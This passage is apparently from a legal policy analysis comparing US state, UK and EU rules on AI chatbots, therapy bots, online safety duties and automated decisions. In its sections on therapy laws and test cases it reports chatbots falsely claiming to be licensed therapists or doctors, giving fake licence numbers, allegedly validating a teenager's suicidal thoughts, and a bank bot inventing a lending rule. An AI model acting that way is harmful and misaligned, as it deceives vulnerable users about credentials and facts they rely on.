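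Georgia's law offers a more direct solution. As Tobey and colleagues describe it, operators have to estimate users' ages only where the risk that users will reach sexually explicit features justifies it. Such a law can define chatbots broadly and still impose few duties on harmless ones. Every public chatbot could have to identify itself as AI and refer suicidal users to help, which are fairly easy requirements to meet, while age estimation and parental controls could depend on what the chatbot can do. Connecticut's law also depends on capability, but it prohibits companies from offering a chatbot to minors if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot is capable of certain harmful interactions. That is a strict test for any general-purpose model, since it can be hard to rule out harmful output.

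A prohibition can also hurt the people it is meant to protect. In a note to legislators attached to its model law, Public Citizen says that abrupt updates to chatbots have triggered mental health crises in users who depended on them, and that children who rely on a chatbot for company may be at risk if they lose access. An operator that learns on January 1 that a new law covers it may find it easiest to close every account that seems to belong to a minor. Gradual changes would be safer, but operators will plan them only if they know beforehand whether the law applies.

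Colorado expects to spend little on enforcing the act. Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *Conversational AI Service Operator Requirements* (2026), the official estimate of the act's budgetary effects, projects a "minimal" workload for the state, so disputed exclusions may go unexamined for some time. But outsiders can check some of them. Anyone who doubts that a fitness-coaching chatbot only talks about fitness can open an account and ask it about something else, whereas a rejected job applicant cannot test how much weight an employer gave to a score.

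## Laws on AI that provides therapy and other licensed services

Some states have a narrower service trigger than the one in laws on public chatbots. It applies when AI delivers a service that only a licensed person may provide, such as psychotherapy. Legislators who use this trigger can borrow from existing rules, such as California's ban on practising psychology without a licence. In Illinois House Democrats' *Rep. Barbara Hernandez Backs AI Healthcare Reform Bill* (2025), Hernandez, an Illinois legislator, said that someone who pretended to be a doctor and diagnosed a patient's stomach pain would face serious consequences, and that she wanted the same for chatbots that imitate therapists.

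### Illinois's therapy law

Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* (HB 1806) prohibits any person or company from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public, including through "Internet-based artificial intelligence", unless a licensed professional conducts the therapy. The state's Department of Financial and Professional Regulation can investigate suspected violations and fine offenders up to $10,000 per violation. The law took effect on August 1, 2025, and other states have since copied it.

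The act defines therapy as services "provided to diagnose, treat, or improve" a person's mental or behavioral health. The word "improve" makes this definition very broad, since a yoga class can improve someone's mental health. The act narrows it with exceptions for religious counseling, peer support, and public self-help materials and educational resources that "do not purport to offer" therapy. A chatbot can't rely on the peer support exception, because the support must come from people with lived experience of mental illness or addiction.

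The act also limits what licensed professionals may do with AI in their own practices:

| Task | May a licensed therapist use AI for it? |
|---|---|
| Administrative support, such as scheduling, billing and messages about appointments | Yes |
| Supplementary support, such as therapy notes and lists of outside resources | Yes, but if the session is recorded or transcribed, only with written notice and the client's consent |
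| Therapeutic recommendations and treatment plans | Only if the therapist reviews and approves them |
| Therapeutic communication, such as reassuring a distressed client or suggesting coping strategies | No |
| Independent therapeutic decisions | No |
| Detecting emotions or mental states | No |

A therapist can comply with the rule on treatment plans by approving every plan the software writes, so the rule has the same weakness as California's test for human involvement in automated decisions. The ban on detecting mental states seems too strict. It appears to prohibit a clinic from using software that reads clients' overnight messages and alerts a therapist to signs of suicidal thoughts, even if the therapist checks every alert. California, by contrast, requires chatbot operators to have a protocol for users who express such thoughts.

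The definition of "licensed professional" also excludes physicians. Taken literally, this would stop psychiatrists from offering therapy in Illinois, which legislators can't have intended. They probably meant to leave physicians to their own licensing rules, in which case the limits in the table apply to psychologists but not to psychiatrists.

### Nevada and Utah

Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025), in force since July 1, 2025, prohibits companies from stating or implying that their AI systems can provide professional mental health care, and from knowingly programming the systems to make such claims. This includes calling a chatbot or its avatar a therapist, counselor or doctor. Companies also may not offer a system "specifically programmed" to provide something that would count as professional mental health care "if provided by a natural person". Each violation carries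 a penalty of up to $15,000. Clinicians may use AI for administrative tasks but not to provide care directly to patients, and public schools may not use it to do a counselor's mental health work.

Imagining a person in the chatbot's place is a hard test to apply. A friend who listens to someone's worries every night may say much the same things as a therapist without practising psychology. The difference is usually the setting, such as an office, a fee and a claim to professional skill. Illinois's definition of therapeutic communication likewise requires a "clinical or professional setting". A chatbot on a phone has no such setting, so the main evidence of what it is becomes the company's description of it.

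Utah allows mental health chatbots but regulates them. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025) covers a chatbot if its conversations resemble those with a therapist and its supplier represents, "or a reasonable person would believe", that it can provide therapy or help someone manage a mental health condition. The chatbot must disclose that it is AI before the first use, after seven days without use and whenever a user asks. The supplier may not sell what users type or use it to choose advertisements.

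The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025) also give suppliers a defence against actions under the state's professional licensing law. To use it, a supplier must file a safety policy with the state and follow it. The policy must describe tests to ensure that the chatbot's output poses no greater risk than therapy with a licensed therapist, which would be difficult to show. The supplier must also document the training data, but a small company that builds its chatbot on another company's general-purpose model may not know what data that model was trained on.

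A separate Utah law covers people in regulated occupations. Route Fifty's *Deepfakes, policing, mental health and more* (2025) reports that the state narrowed the 2024 version because a sponsor, Kirk Cullimore, had come to think it was too broad. The Utah Legislature's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) now requires licensed people to tell clients that they are interacting with generative AI only if the interaction is "high-risk". Such interactions include collecting health data and giving personal financial, legal, medical or mental health advice that someone could rely on for a significant decision.

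This duty falls on the licence holder, so it doesn't apply to a software company that gives the same advice without a licence. It probably doesn't apply to lawyers either, although the list includes legal advice. The law defines a regulated occupation as one that Utah's Department of Commerce regulates, and the state Supreme Court regulates lawyers. A law firm's chatbot would still have to identify itself as AI if a customer clearly asked.

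### The spread of these laws in 2026

Rhode Island and Vermont passed laws modeled on Illinois's in June 2026, according to *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026), a survey published by an app maker. Tennessee's law, in force since July, only prohibits advertising or representing that AI is, or can act as, a qualified mental health professional. Moen counts six states with laws aimed at AI therapy, including Utah. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) leaves out Utah and adds Maine and Colorado, whose chatbot law prohibits presenting a chatbot's output as licensed advice. Despite Ruder's title, Tennessee's law is not a full ban, because a company can offer the same chatbot there under a different description.

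California nearly enacted a similar law, SB 903. The first version used wording close to Illinois's, as the digests in CalMatters' *SB 903* (2026) show. The final version let providers of psychotherapy use AI only for administrative and supplementary support, and prohibited anyone from advertising or purporting to offer psychotherapy through companion chatbots. The Assembly passed it 74 to 1 and the Senate 40 to 0, but the governor vetoed it on September 30, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026).

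An earlier draft of the bill restricted the "use of artificial intelligence" but defined this as using AI to assist with psychotherapy. According to California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 903* (2026), this implied no restriction on handing psychotherapy over to AI entirely. The committee's amendments corrected the problem.

In medicine, states have so far relied more on protecting professional titles. California's AB 489, enacted in 2025, prohibits an AI system's advertising or functions from implying that a licensed health professional is providing its care or advice. Under this law, a chatbot can still suggest a diagnosis as long as it doesn't pose as a doctor.

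Pennsylvania is on neither list of states with therapy laws, but it has sued over chatbots that claim to be licensed. White (2026), in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose as doctors*, reports that a state task force began looking for such chatbots in February and that the state sued Character.AI in May. Spotlight PA, a news organisation, then ran a similar test. It identified ten popular companion and role-playing chatbots, and characters on five sites gave it false Pennsylvania medical licence numbers.

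The reporter chose an existing character where possible and otherwise wrote a description to create a doctor character. The existing characters are better evidence against the companies, which can argue that a user who wrote a description was asking for fiction. Still, a regulator can easily prove that a character gave a false licence number, because one saved conversation is enough.

### Four products near the boundary

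The table gives the most likely result for each product. None of the three laws mentions general-purpose assistants.

| Product | Illinois | Nevada | Utah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wellness app whose chatbot suggests ways to cope with low moods | Unclear | Probably allowed if sold as self-help | Allowed, with disclosures and limits on data use |
| Meditation coach that plays fixed recordings | Allowed | Allowed | Not covered |
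| Note-taking tool in a therapist's office | Allowed, with consent | Allowed if the therapist checks the notes | Probably no disclosure duty |
| General assistant that a user treats as a therapist | Probably not covered | Probably not covered | May be covered |

The wellness app improves mental health if it works, so in Illinois it must qualify for the self-help exception. That exception covers "materials" and "resources", words that fit a workbook better than a chatbot that replies to a user's account of her day. Nevada's exception mentions "other products", but it protects only advertisements and statements about them. A court would have to infer that the state also allows the products themselves. That inference seems reasonable, since allowing advertisements for a prohibited app would make little sense.

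A meditation coach app that only plays recordings is easy to classify, and Utah expressly excludes "guided meditations" with scripted output. Suppose the vendor adds a language model, and a user tells the coach that she has panic attacks at work. The coach writes her a four-week program of breathing exercises and asks each evening how her day went. Because it now treats a particular person's problem, Utah's law would probably apply from that update. In Illinois and Nevada, the vendor would have to argue that the coach is still self-help.

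The note-taking tool fits the licensing trigger best, because the therapist knows that the rules apply and can lose a licence for ignoring them. Software that writes down a client's statement "I felt anxious" only records her words, but software that infers anxiety from her voice detects an emotion, which Illinois prohibits even when the therapist reviews the note. According to the California committee, more than a quarter of the American Psychiatric Association members who answered a 2026 survey use AI for clinical notes.

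The general assistant may give a user the same breathing program as the meditation coach, but it probably falls outside Illinois's definition because its vendor doesn't provide the service in order to treat anyone. Nevada's law covers only systems "specifically programmed" for care. That phrase could discourage vendors from useful work such as hiring psychologists to improve an assistant's replies to distressed users, because such work makes the assistant more specifically programmed for care.

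Utah's reasonable-person test could cover the assistant, since many people believe it can help them manage anxiety. If so, the vendor could not use a Utah user's messages to choose advertisements, even if most of the messages were about recipes. A vendor that sells advertising would therefore have reason to contest that reading.

### How many people use assistants for emotional support

Estimates of chatbot use for psychological support depend heavily on whether researchers count people or messages. A July 2025 survey of Americans by Rousmaniere and colleagues, which the California committee cites, found that nearly half of respondents with mental health challenges reported having used a chatbot for psychological support. Most of those users found its responses helpful. The figure does not apply to the general public.

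The 2% figure from OpenAI's study of ChatGPT, by contrast, is a share of messages. The two results are compatible, because if half of an assistant's users sent one message in 25 about their feelings and the other half sent none, 2% of all messages would be about feelings. The share of messages therefore understates how many people ask for support, while the survey doesn't show how much they rely on it. Neither figure separates out the users who treat an assistant as their therapist, whom these laws are meant to protect.

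### Arguments for and against the licensing trigger

Supporters of these laws argue that the service is familiar and that a regulator already exists. In a 2024 letter to the Federal Trade Commission, the American Psychological Association argued that the rules against unqualified people calling themselves psychologists should also apply to chatbots. It cited a lawsuit by the mother of Sewell Setzer III, a boy who died by suicide in 2024. She alleges that a Character.AI chatbot falsely told him it had been a licensed therapist since 1999.

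California's hospital and medical associations replied that existing licensing laws already prohibit AI from delivering psychotherapy, and that SB 903 would also restrict software that directs patients to the right care. If they are right about existing law, the new statutes mainly add clarity and fines. The clarity is useful because a software company may not realise that rules written for people apply to it. But existing regulators are less well equipped than the argument suggests, because a licensing board's strongest penalty is to take away a licence, which a software company doesn't have.

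Professional associations also have an interest in limiting competition. In *AI regulation in Nevada*, NASW-NV, the state's association of social workers, says it led the push for Nevada's law, and associations of psychologists and family therapists co-sponsored California's bill. Their interest in limiting competition is a reason to check their evidence, but it doesn't make their concern about false credentials wrong.

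A more serious objection is that coverage depends on how a company labels its product. If a vendor renames its "AI therapist" a "wellness companion" and removes the word "therapy" from its website, it has a much better defence in Illinois, although users get the same replies. Labels matter because someone who believes a chatbot is licensed is more likely to trust it, but they matter less for users of general assistants. In another lawsuit, the family of 16-year-old Adam Raine alleges that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts for months and discouraged him from seeking his family's help. A law against unlicensed therapy would probably not have applied, because OpenAI doesn't sell ChatGPT as a therapist. Utah's test handles relabelling better, since it also depends on what a reasonable person would believe.

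Critics also worry that bans could reduce access to treatment. Reason Foundation's *Nevada's ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* argues that Nevada may be denying residents a safe and effective new form of care. The Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots*, which supports restrictions, acknowledges that nearly one-third of Californians live in areas with too few mental health providers.

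The evidence that chatbots can replace those providers is limited. In a trial with 70 college students, using Woebot, a chatbot with pre-written replies, for two weeks reduced symptoms of depression. The California committee estimates that such chatbots provide roughly half the benefit of ordinary cognitive behavioral therapy, mostly for people with mild or moderate problems. That benefit is still worth having for someone who can't find a therapist. Illinois's act has no exception for a chatbot that has done well in trials, whereas a June 2026 draft of California's bill would have let therapists use one that the Food and Drug Administration had approved for the purpose.

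Illinois's ban probably cuts off less help than critics fear, since general assistants remain available, but it may move people from specialised products to those assistants. In 2025, Woebot closed its app, which had served about 1.5 million people. The committee attributes the closure to problems with federal marketing authorisation and to competition from assistants such as ChatGPT.

The free-speech objection to banning AI therapy is that talk therapy consists of words, so a ban restricts what a company's software may tell people. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the US Supreme Court declined to treat professional speech as a separate category with less protection, though it accepted that states may regulate professional conduct that incidentally involves speech. Rules against falsely claiming to hold a licence should be the easiest to defend, because the Constitution gives misleading commercial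 claims little protection. Nevada's ban on systems programmed to provide care is more open to challenge, since it could apply to a chatbot that is honest about being software and gives sound advice. Illinois's act is open to a similar challenge because it prohibits providing therapy as well as advertising it.

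## Online safety law and chatbots that fit none of its categories

US states wrote their chatbot laws after chatbots became popular, so legislators could describe a product they had seen. The UK and the EU started from general laws on online services, designed for social networks and search engines. The British government published its first draft of the Online Safety Act in May 2021, eighteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the EU adopted its Digital Services Act (DSA) a month before the release. Both laws use service triggers, and regulators now have to apply them to assistants that can search the web, write a story and console a lonely teenager in one conversation.

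### Three categories and a gap

The UK's media regulator, Ofcom, enforces the Online Safety Act. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) lists three kinds of service that the Act regulates:

- user-to-user services, where people can share content with one another, such as social networks;
- search services, which let people search more than one website or database;
- services that publish pornographic images, video or audio.

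User-to-user and search services must assess and reduce the risk of illegal content and protect children from some legal content. Pornography services must check ages. None of these duties apply to a chatbot that interacts only with its user, doesn't search multiple websites or databases to answer, and can't generate pornography.

The categories reflect where harmful material mostly came from in 2021. Somebody else had put it online, and the regulated company spread it or helped people find it. A chatbot company's own system produces the material, and the Act has no category for such material unless it is pornographic.

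The Online Safety Act draws some odd distinctions between chatbots. In November 2024 Ofcom published an open letter about generative AI. It followed cases, recounted in Taylor Wessing's *The applicability of the Online Safety Act to generative AI*, in which users had created chatbots that imitated dead children. According to the letter, when a user creates a chatbot that others can talk to, its output is user-generated content. If the company running the service had made the same character itself and offered it only for private conversations, the Act would generally not have applied to its replies.

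According to DLA Piper's *Online Safety Act chatbots and gen AI*, the letter also covers apps whose users can share a chatbot's output with each other, even if few of them do. A companion app could therefore come under the Act by adding a group chat and fall outside it again by removing the feature.

Even when the Act covers a service, its duties on illegal content and children's safety apply to AI output only if users share it with each other or encounter it in or through search results (Ofcom, 2026). The table shows how this applies to a chatbot with web search and a group chat.

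| What a user does | Do the Act's duties cover the output? |
|---|---|
| Asks privately about methods of self-harm, and the chatbot answers from its model | No |
| Asks the same question, and the chatbot searches several websites first | Yes, for what appears in or through the search results |
| Asks privately for a sexual image | Only the duty to check ages, if the image is pornographic |
| Asks privately for a sexual story in text | Probably not, because the pornography category lists only images, video and audio |
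| Posts any of these in the group chat | Yes |

A 14-year-old might get nearly the same answer about self-harm with or without a web search, and may not notice whether the chatbot ran one. Companies also disagree about whether generative AI is a search service, as a peer complained in a House of Lords debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*. MLex's *AI chatbots tackled 'case by case' under UK online safety law* reports that Ofcom admitted that chatbots such as ChatGPT occupy a grey area.

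### What Ofcom could investigate about Grok

The gap became a political problem in January 2026, when people used Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to create sexualised images of real people, including children. Grok was available through an account on the social network X and as a standalone service. Ofcom contacted X on January 5 and opened a formal investigation a week later.

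X is a user-to-user service, so Ofcom could ask whether it had assessed the risk of illegal images spreading, reduced that risk, and taken the images down quickly. But in its February 3 update, Ofcom said it was "currently unable to investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service". It could therefore act against the company over an image made with Grok only if someone had made or posted the image on X.

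Ofcom was still considering whether to investigate xAI under the rules on pornography, which require age checks. Those rules protect children from seeing pornography, but they do little for a woman whose colleague makes a fake nude image of her, because the service meets this part of the Act once it has checked that he is an adult.

Criminal law covered more of the problem than the Online Safety Act did. It was already illegal to share intimate images of someone without their consent, including AI-generated ones. On February 6 it also became illegal to create such images or ask for them to be created. The police could therefore pursue a user who requested one, but Ofcom could not require the standalone service to make such requests harder to fulfil.

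### The government's new power

Lewis Silkin's *Online safety reforms to be fast tracked amid rising AI risks* (2026) reports that on February 16 the government promised to bring chatbot providers under the Online Safety Act's duties on illegal content. Two weeks later, ministers proposed an amendment to a crime bill already before Parliament. In *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*, Hanson and Levitt (2026) justified the amendment by citing the Act's "uneven application" to generative AI.

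The bill became law in April as the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). It lets ministers amend the Online Safety Act by regulations to reduce the risk of harm from illegal AI-generated content, or from the use of AI services to commit or assist certain serious offences. The 2026 Act does not itself regulate any chatbot, and both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations.

The power applies to any "AI service", which means an internet service that can generate AI content, or has a part that can, "no matter what proportion of content on the service is AI-generated". This definition avoids the problem of deciding whether a chatbot is a search engine, but it also seems to cover an online bank with a help chatbot, a photo app with an AI filter, and the email program whose assistant compared ten job applicants. The statute's only definition of AI is that it is "short for artificial intelligence".

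Ministers can narrow the bill's scope later by exempting kinds of service and setting thresholds, and they can impose different duties on different services. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026) argues that chatbots need tailored duties because they work differently from social networks and search engines, and that the government did not yet have the evidence to write those duties into the bill. This is a fair reason to wait, but it left Parliament to approve a scope clause without knowing which services it would end up covering.

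Baroness Kidron, a peer who campaigns for children's safety online, made this objection in March. In Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), she said the "very broad power is not matched by substance", because the power did not define a chatbot and covered only illegal content. A chatbot that encourages a child to depend on it emotionally may do serious harm without producing anything illegal.

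Another peer in the same debate raised a problem with the word "illegal". Many offences depend on what a person intended, and a chatbot has no human intent. If a chatbot encourages a user to kill himself, a company might argue that nobody committed an offence and the reply was therefore not illegal content. The peer wanted the regulations to remove the need to prove human intent for AI output. The power lets ministers change how the Act's rules on illegal content apply to AI, so they could do this, but they are not required to.

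### The position in December 2026

On December 8, 2026 the government opened a seven-week consultation on how to use the power. Reuters' *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026) reports that the consultation proposes a new category of AI services under Ofcom, and that ministers are asking how, rather than whether, to close the gap. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's press release, *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026), says the consultation also covers image, video and audio generators and "tools that act on a user's behalf". The News International's *UK moves to bring standalone AI chatbots under Online Safety Act* (2026) also lists code generators and mentions targeted exemptions.

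The consultation closes on January 26, 2027, and the government plans to put regulations before Parliament later that year. Providers would then have to assess and reduce the risk that their service produces illegal content. Ofcom could fine a company that fails to do this up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Until those duties apply, a one-to-one chatbot that neither searches nor generates pornography remains outside the Act.

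The delay matters because so many children use these services. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) found that both children and adults turn to them for companionship. The planned regulations won't cover legal content that harms children. According to Reed Smith's *UK Online Safety Act 2023*, Ofcom recommended in October adding content about depression and body stigma to the Act's list of material harmful to children, but not chatbot content, because new legislation might deal with it. Separate restrictions on chatbots for under-18s, which The News International describes as upcoming, may fill part of this gap.

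### ChatGPT search and the 45 million threshold

The DSA puts its heaviest duties on online platforms and online search engines with an average of at least 45 million monthly active users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. These services must assess and reduce the risks they pose to society, including risks to minors and to people's mental well-being, and pay for independent audits. The duties begin only after the European Commission has designated the service.

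A private conversation with a chatbot doesn't fit the DSA's definition of an online platform, which requires a service to store users' information and spread it to the public. The definition of an online search engine fits better. It covers an intermediary service that lets users search, in principle, all websites by entering a query on any subject, and that returns results "in any format", so a written answer with links seems to qualify just as a list of links does.

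OpenAI's best counterargument is that an "intermediary" passes on other people's information, while a language model writes its own text. This is persuasive when ChatGPT writes a poem, but much less so when it searches the web and summarises news articles, because the user is then relying on it to find and select other people's information.

OpenAI publishes user figures under the DSA for ChatGPT's search function only. It reported an average of about 11.2 million monthly EU users for the six months to October 2024, 41.3 million for the six months to March 2025, and 120.4 million for the six months to September 2025. The last figure is more than two and a half times the threshold for designation. The Commission said in autumn 2025 that it was assessing the numbers, but had not designated the service by the start of 2026.

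Under the DSA, someone is an active user of a search engine if they submitted a query and saw indexed information in response. A person who asks ChatGPT only for poems and recipes may never count, while one who asks for a football score probably does. OpenAI's own decisions also determine much of the user count. It opened search to all free account holders in December 2024 and to people without accounts in February 2025, which must explain part of the rise. The model often decides whether to search, so a change in its training could add or remove millions of users from the count even if people kept using ChatGPT in the same way.

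### Search inside an assistant, and an assistant inside something else

If regulators treat an assistant as a search engine, they must decide how much of the assistant counts as one. Suppose a 15-year-old asks ChatGPT for news about a singer and then talks to it for two hours about wanting to disappear. If only the search function counts, the DSA's extra duties cover the request for news but not the conversation that legislators would worry about. If the whole assistant counts, the duties also cover a lot of activity unrelated to search, such as fixing a spreadsheet.

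The DSA could cover a chatbot in part. A designated company must assess risks from its service and "its related systems", including algorithmic ones. The model that writes the search answers could be a related system, so the company might have to test how it responds to suicidal users who arrive through a search. This duty is harder to extend to conversations that involve no search.

The UK's *Online Safety Act 2023* also defines a search service broadly, as one that "is, or includes, a search engine". Read literally, this definition covers a word processor whose assistant can search several websites. The duties apply only to search content, which keeps this result from being absurd. The Act also exempts some internal business tools, but that exemption does not cover a word processor that a student pays for at home.

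An assistant's regulatory coverage usually increases when a company puts it into a social network. The European Commission opened its own investigation of X on January 26, 2026, and could examine Grok's features there because it had designated X in 2023. The standalone Grok service had no such designation. Under Colorado's chatbot law, by contrast, building a chatbot into another app can remove it from coverage. Neither approach matches the risk very closely, since a private chat with Grok is much the same on X as in the standalone service.

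UK law also only partly covers assistants inside social networks. The Act can treat a bot as a user, but only if the network's provider doesn't control it. If a network offers its own assistant in a private window, the assistant's replies are therefore probably not user-generated content, even though the network itself is fully regulated. A reply becomes user-generated content when someone posts it. Ofcom can then deal with the spread of a harmful reply, but it can't deal with one that only a single child reads.

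### Adding a category or defining the function

The UK has chosen to add a category. The best reason is that the existing duties don't suit chatbots. A social network can take down an illegal post, but a chatbot's next illegal reply doesn't exist until someone prompts it, so the provider has to test the model and filter its output in advance. With a separate category, Ofcom can write rules for this testing and filtering without changing those for search engines and social networks. It also makes clear that a company running only a chatbot is covered, which is often unclear under the present Act.

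Lauro Fava, a lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons, expects tailored rules to complicate an Act that he already considers too prescriptive. An assistant that can search, share and generate may belong to three categories, and its provider would need to know which rules apply to each reply. A new category can also become outdated as quickly as the old ones. The original Act already needs amending to cover chatbots, although it should be fully in effect only by mid-2027 (Woodhouse, 2026, *The Online Safety Act*).

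Alternatively, a law could define services by what they do for users, covering any service that supplies content to the public on request, whether it finds the content or generates it. The government's complaint in its press release that "two chatbots that pose a similar risk can have different protections" supports this approach. A functional definition would also have covered standalone Grok from the start, whether or not it was a search engine.

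The DSA defines a search engine by its function, and the phrase "in any format" let that definition extend, without an amendment, to chatbots that nobody had in mind when it was written. But the only function it describes is searching, so even a generous court could not extend it to companionship or image generation. A wider functional definition would cover too much, because spelling correctors and translation apps also supply content on request. The law would then need exemptions, and disputes would shift to those.

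The UK's "AI service" definition already comes close to this because it depends on what a service can generate, so it needs a limit based on risk. A sensible limit would be to cover only services that let users request almost anything and receive it without a person checking it first. That would include ChatGPT and standalone Grok but not a bank's chatbot that chooses between forty prepared answers. An email assistant might qualify too, because it can draft a fraudulent message as easily as an ordinary one. Its supplier would then have to make fraud harder but would have no duty to the ten job applicants, because their problem is a decision about them, not illegal content.

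## Six everyday software features tested against each trigger

The answer to the manager's question about ten job applicants differs under almost every law described so far, but a trigger that handles this one case badly might still work for most software. The six features below differ in who chose to use the model and how closely anyone looked at its output. In two of them, it is unclear whether anyone made a decision.

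### The features

1. A ranking button in recruitment software. A recruiter presses it, and the software orders 80 applicants by how well they match the job description. She reads the first 20 applications and interviews five people.
2. A language-model function in a spreadsheet. A letting agent has 40 applications for one flat and types a formula that asks the model to label each applicant "strong", "possible" or "weak" from their covering letter. He looks over all 40 rows, including the columns for income and references, and offers the flat to someone labelled "strong".
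3. A meeting assistant that records six job interviews and writes half a page on each. The manager who held the interviews reads the summaries beside her own notes before she chooses.
4. An email assistant that reorders the inbox. Sixty job applications arrive by email. Without anyone asking, the assistant puts the messages it predicts the manager will care about at the top, and 15 applications sink below the newsletters. She stops reading when she has enough good candidates, so she never sees those 15. She doesn't know that the assistant reorders her mail.
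5. A general chat assistant. A loan officer pastes in a customer's application and asks whether he should lend, although the vendor's terms prohibit this use. The assistant advises against it. The officer, who has also read the file, refuses the loan.
6. A bank's customer-service bot. A customer asks about a home loan for first-time buyers, and the bot tells her that she doesn't qualify because she changed jobs last year. The bank has no such rule. She never applies.

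### What each law covers

The table assumes that everyone involved is in the jurisdiction whose law heads the column, and that each business is large enough for California's rules to apply. Each cell gives the likely answer and the words or facts that decide it. The answers are readings of the texts, since no court or regulator has ruled on any of the six features. "Doubtful" marks cases where a good lawyer could argue either side.

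| Feature | New York City hiring law | GDPR Article 22 | California ADMT rules | Colorado ADMT act | EU AI Act (high-risk) | Colorado chatbot law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking button | Probably: sole reliance, for the 60 unread applications | Probably: "solely", for the same 60 | Yes: no human involvement, for the same 60 | Yes: "ranking" | Yes: filtering applications | No |
| Spreadsheet function for renters | No: jobs only | Doubtful: "solely" | Probably not: he looked at other information | Probably: "large language models" | Probably not: renting is not a listed use | No |
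| Interview summaries | Probably not: no score or recommendation | No: "solely" | No: human involvement | Probably not: "solely to summarize" | Doubtful: evaluating candidates, or a "preparatory task" | No |
| Reordered inbox | Doubtful: did the employer "use" it? | Doubtful: "decision" | Doubtful: "decision" | Doubtful: "organize" or "constraining" | Probably not: intended purpose | No |
| Loan officer's chat assistant | No: jobs only | Probably not: "solely" | Probably not: human involvement | Doubtful: "intended by a person" | Probably not: intended purpose | Probably, but its duties protect the officer |
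| Bank's bot | No: jobs only | Doubtful: "decision" | Doubtful: "decision" | Probably not: "acceptable use policy" | Probably not: intended purpose | No: customer service |

The ranking button is the easiest case, and every decision trigger covers at least part of it. The laws differ in which of the 75 rejected applicants they protect. The recruiter read 15 of those applications and left 60 unread. Colorado's act probably covers all 75, although the employer could try to show that the ranking hardly mattered for the 15 whose applications were read. California's rules cover the other 60 and probably not the 15.

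The split is awkward for the employer because it has to give notice before anyone presses the button. According to Zweifel-Keegan, California's notice must explain whether the output is the only factor and what role the human plays. For this process, the answer depends on whether an applicant comes 20th or 21st, so the notice would have to describe both cases.

Colorado's spreadsheet exclusion doesn't cover the letting agent, however a court reads it, because he used a language model in the spreadsheet itself. He could argue that the labels were a minor factor beside income and references. In Europe, the AI Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include private renting, but it includes assessing creditworthiness. A vendor that sold the function to predict which tenants will pay might therefore come under the Act, while one that sold it to judge covering letters would not.

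CCIA, the technology trade association, gave Colorado a nearly identical interview case as an example of software that does *not* materially influence a decision. In its example, the assistant drafts a summary and the hiring manager reviews it afresh alongside independent notes. The answer is less certain in the EU, because the Act's employment entry covers evaluating candidates. A summary that lists what an applicant said about her last job is preparatory, but one that describes her as "hesitant about budgets" is partly an evaluation.

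### Two cases without a clear decision

The reordered inbox is the hardest of the six features to classify. Decision triggers require a decision about the applicant, but the manager decided only about the applicants she saw, and in effect turned down the other 15 without knowing they had applied.

The usual tests help little here, as CCIA's proposed indicators show. CCIA suggests that output is potentially material if it narrows the options a person sees, but not if it merely organises information. The inbox does both, because it narrows the options by organising the information. Another indicator is whether the decision-maker can easily disregard the output, which she can't do if she doesn't know that it exists. Colorado's August draft comes closer to fitting the inbox, since its presumption extended to output that someone uses "to screen data made available to the decision-maker". That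 wording covers the inbox if output can be "used" without anyone intending it.

Even if the act applied, the firm could not easily comply. It would owe each rejected applicant an explanation within 30 days of the decision. CCIA asked the state when that period begins if a score on day 1 contributes to a decision on day 30. For the 15 applicants, the period might begin when their messages moved down the list, when the manager stopped reading or when she filled the job.

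The bank's bot gave a customer a false answer with no human involved, and she lost her chance at a loan, yet no column has a confident "yes". She could argue that Colorado's definition reaches beyond formal decisions, because the statute covers any "decision, determination, or action" about a consumer that relates to her access to lending, and telling someone that she doesn't qualify sounds like a determination.

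However, the act's exclusion for chat technology closely describes such a bot. The bank can probably rely on that exclusion if it never meant the bot to decide anything and has a policy that prohibits using the bot's answers in such decisions. The act also excludes "communication of decisions" as a routine process, but here the bot communicated a decision that the bank had never made.

This is a gap in the decision trigger's coverage, but widening the trigger might not help much. A right to human review is of little use to a customer who believes the bot and leaves. Ordinary rules against misleading customers seem better suited to the problem, and Colorado's act expressly leaves existing consumer protection law in place.

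California's rules may not apply in either bank case. California's privacy law exempts personal information covered by the main federal financial privacy statute, which probably includes much of a bank's loan file. If so, the loan officer's case does not trigger California's rules, however carelessly he worked. Colorado's act applies to various data sets that California's rules exempt, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Publishes Draft ADMT Regulations* (2026).

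Service-based triggers cover only the chat assistant, and only if it is open to the public. The duties they impose protect the loan officer using the assistant, but not the borrower. The laws on AI therapy cover none of the six features. Britain's planned rules for AI services could cover several, but they would address illegal content, not refused loans.

### Changing one thing at a time

A good trigger's result should change if, and only if, the risk to the person changes. The next table shows how four common changes affect the result under each law, with everything else held constant. The last row shows how each change affects the risk to the applicant, tenant or customer.

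| | Vendor adds a model | User changes the purpose | Reviewer takes less care | Supplier edits its terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City hiring law | Changes if the computer starts choosing what counts | Changes if the new purpose is screening applicants | Changes if the output becomes the only or heaviest factor | No change |
| GDPR Article 22 | No change | Changes | Changes | No change |
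| California ADMT rules | No change | Changes | Changes | No change |
| Colorado ADMT act | Changes for spreadsheets | Changes | Mostly alters the evidence | Changes for chat assistants |
| EU AI Act | Changes if the new function serves a listed use | Changes only if the firm sets the system up for the new use | No change | Changes |
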